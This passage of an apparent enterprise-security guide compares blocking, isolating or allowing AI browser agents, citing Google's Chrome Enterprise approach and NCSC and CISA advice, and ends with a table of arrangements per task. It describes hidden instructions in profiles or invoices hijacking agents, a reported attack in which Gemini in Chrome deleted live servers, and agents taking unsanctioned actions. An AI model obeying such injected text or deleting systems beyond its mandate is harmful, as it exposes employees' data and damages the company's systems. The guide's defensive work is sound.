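Other measures are expensive. If 200 employees each want an agent that works in four applications, giving every agent its own accounts means 800 new accounts, and many suppliers charge for each one. If teams of ten share accounts, the company needs only 80, but the applications' logs identify only the team, and a hijacked agent can use every permission that anyone in the team needed. Somebody also has to patch the agents' machines and update the allowlists when a supplier changes its website.

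Isolating an agent makes some work impossible. Francis Fabrizi, a security analyst interviewed by ITPro, says a strong use of AI browsers is combining information from all of a person's open tabs, which an agent in an empty browser can't see. If an invoice looks wrong because the supplier agreed a discount by email, an agent without access to the mailbox will probably report an error that the employee could have explained. In the same article, Lee calls the productivity gains "real", though neither Lee nor Fabrizi gives a measurement.

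The more tasks isolation rules out, the more it resembles a ban, and employees may look for ways around it. A company that isolates its agents should therefore make it easy to request access to another site, and answer within a day or so. It can refuse the request, but employees who never get an answer are likely to use their own tools.

### Google's case for the employee's browser

*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) sets out Google's case for letting the agent work in the employee's browser, which already has their open documents, corporate identity and company rules. For example, a recruiter's agent could scan public profiles and create files in the company's applicant system. A finance team's agent could log in to several billing sites, download the invoices and reconcile them.

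Berschadski directs product management for Chrome Enterprise, and some of the controls in the post belong to its paid version, Chrome Enterprise Premium. That version includes data loss prevention, software that looks for outgoing confidential data and blocks the transfer. It also applies the employee's access limits to the agent, so the agent can't export data that the employee isn't allowed to export. Chrome's history labels pages that the agent opened in the background, which helps an investigator separate the agent's browsing from the employee's.

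Even with the access limit, a hijacked agent has all of the employee's rights. Data loss prevention is useful against a bulk leak, but it may have nothing to block when an agent changes a bank account number within the payroll site. Google's own examples look riskier than the post suggests. The recruiter's agent is signed in to a system full of applicants' personal details while it reads profiles that strangers wrote. The finance agent has several billing accounts open while it reads documents from outside the company. These may be good uses of an agent, but a hidden instruction in one profile or invoice could expose everything else in those sessions.

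Google relies on Chrome's built-in safeguards to prevent this, including a second model that checks the agent's actions, limits on which sites it can use, and confirmation prompts. Berschadski writes that the checking model vetoes a hijacked action "instantly", but doesn't report how often it misses one. The post appeared on 4 August 2026, the day before Zenity's researchers presented an attack in which Gemini in Chrome deleted live servers.

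Google patched the flaws that Zenity reported. It also runs automated attacks against Chrome and pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for a verified breach of the agent's security boundaries. Customers can reasonably expect Google to fix the flaws it learns about, but until it fixes a flaw, the vulnerable agent still has access to the employee's logged-in sessions.

A managed browser is also useful to companies that reject Google's argument about agents. Administrators can use its extension controls to decide which agents run, so it is one of the better ways to enforce a ban. Palo Alto Networks reports that Gartner predicts 30% of enterprises will be using secure enterprise browsers to check and control extensions by 2029.

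### What government agencies advise

On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced guidance on AI agents that it wrote with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is not a co-author, so the guidance is not a NIST standard.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from ASD's ACSC, asks organisations to consider other ways of handling repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. This is good advice that people debating browser agents tend to overlook. For example, a company could cancel a report that nobody reads instead of having an agent copy figures into it every week. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) summarised the guidance in a blog post, republished by New Business, as a case for starting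 small and using agents only for low-risk tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* adds a warning that agents may act faster than people can review.

The NCSC published more detailed interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI systems took unsanctioned actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, it tells organisations not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards, and to count signed-in sessions as part of an agent's blast radius. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC also recommends always running agents in a sandbox, denying network access by default where possible, and giving each agent its own identity.

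The NCSC grades network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access to no external network, with the model running locally. A browser agent at the highest level couldn't open public websites, so that level suits only work on internal applications. A second scale covers computing, from an agent that shares a machine with other work to one on dedicated hardware.

Turner reports that organisations may want to run agents only in office hours at first, and allow nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. The NCSC also wants a stop control that can cut the connection between an agent and its model. This should work well on a browser agent because it can't choose another click without the model. However, a script already running in a page could continue.

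The NCSC wrote its advice mainly for organisations that build environments for highly autonomous agents, and a small firm choosing a browser extension won't be able to follow all of it. The agency plans to replace the advice with formal guidance, but the current version is much closer to isolation than to Google's position. It is consistent with the NCSC's earlier warning, reported by SecurityBrief UK, that prompt injection may not be fully preventable.

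### Choosing an arrangement for each task

Blocking is a sensible default for any agent the company hasn't assessed, and it gives the company time to set up an isolated one. For regular work on real data, the strongest argument is for isolation, because it limits the damage even when the vendor's safeguards fail.

Google's arrangement is easiest to justify for employees whose accounts give access to very little. A company might reasonably allow it for a shop assistant whose browser is signed in only to the staff rota. It is a poor choice for a finance director, even for a trivial task, because the director's other sessions are open in the same browser. Chrome limits which sites the agent may use, but this reduces the risk only to the extent that the limits work.

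None of the arrangements below uses the employee's own sessions. Where an application can't provide a suitable agent account, the employee can do the final step by hand. If that step takes as long as the whole task, the company probably doesn't need an agent for it. Before the agent starts, the security team should work out what a hijacked agent could do within a minute, because one unexpected permission can invalidate the reasoning in the table.

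| Task | Arrangement | Reason | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public research | A hosted browser with no logins or company files, open to public sites but not private addresses | The agent has almost nothing confidential to leak | A hostile page can supply false information, and the research question itself may be sensitive |
| Testing the company's own site | A virtual machine that can reach only a test copy, with invented data and test accounts | A mistake or injection damages only test records | The test copy may still send real emails or connect to a live payment service |
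| Updating a customer database | An isolated browser that can reach only the database, with an agent account that edits only the necessary fields and can't export | The agent can't take the whole database at once or change unrelated fields | It can still enter wrong details, or copy one customer's data into a field that another customer sees |
| Handling email | A separate mailbox that receives only forwarded messages, with permission to write drafts but not send them or change settings | The agent can't read password-reset codes or forward the employee's mail | An employee may send a harmful draft without reading it closely |
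| Administering cloud systems | No agent in the live console; an isolated agent drafts a script, and an administrator reviews it, tests it and runs it | One action in the console can delete a live server or create a new login key | The administrator may miss a harmful line in the script |
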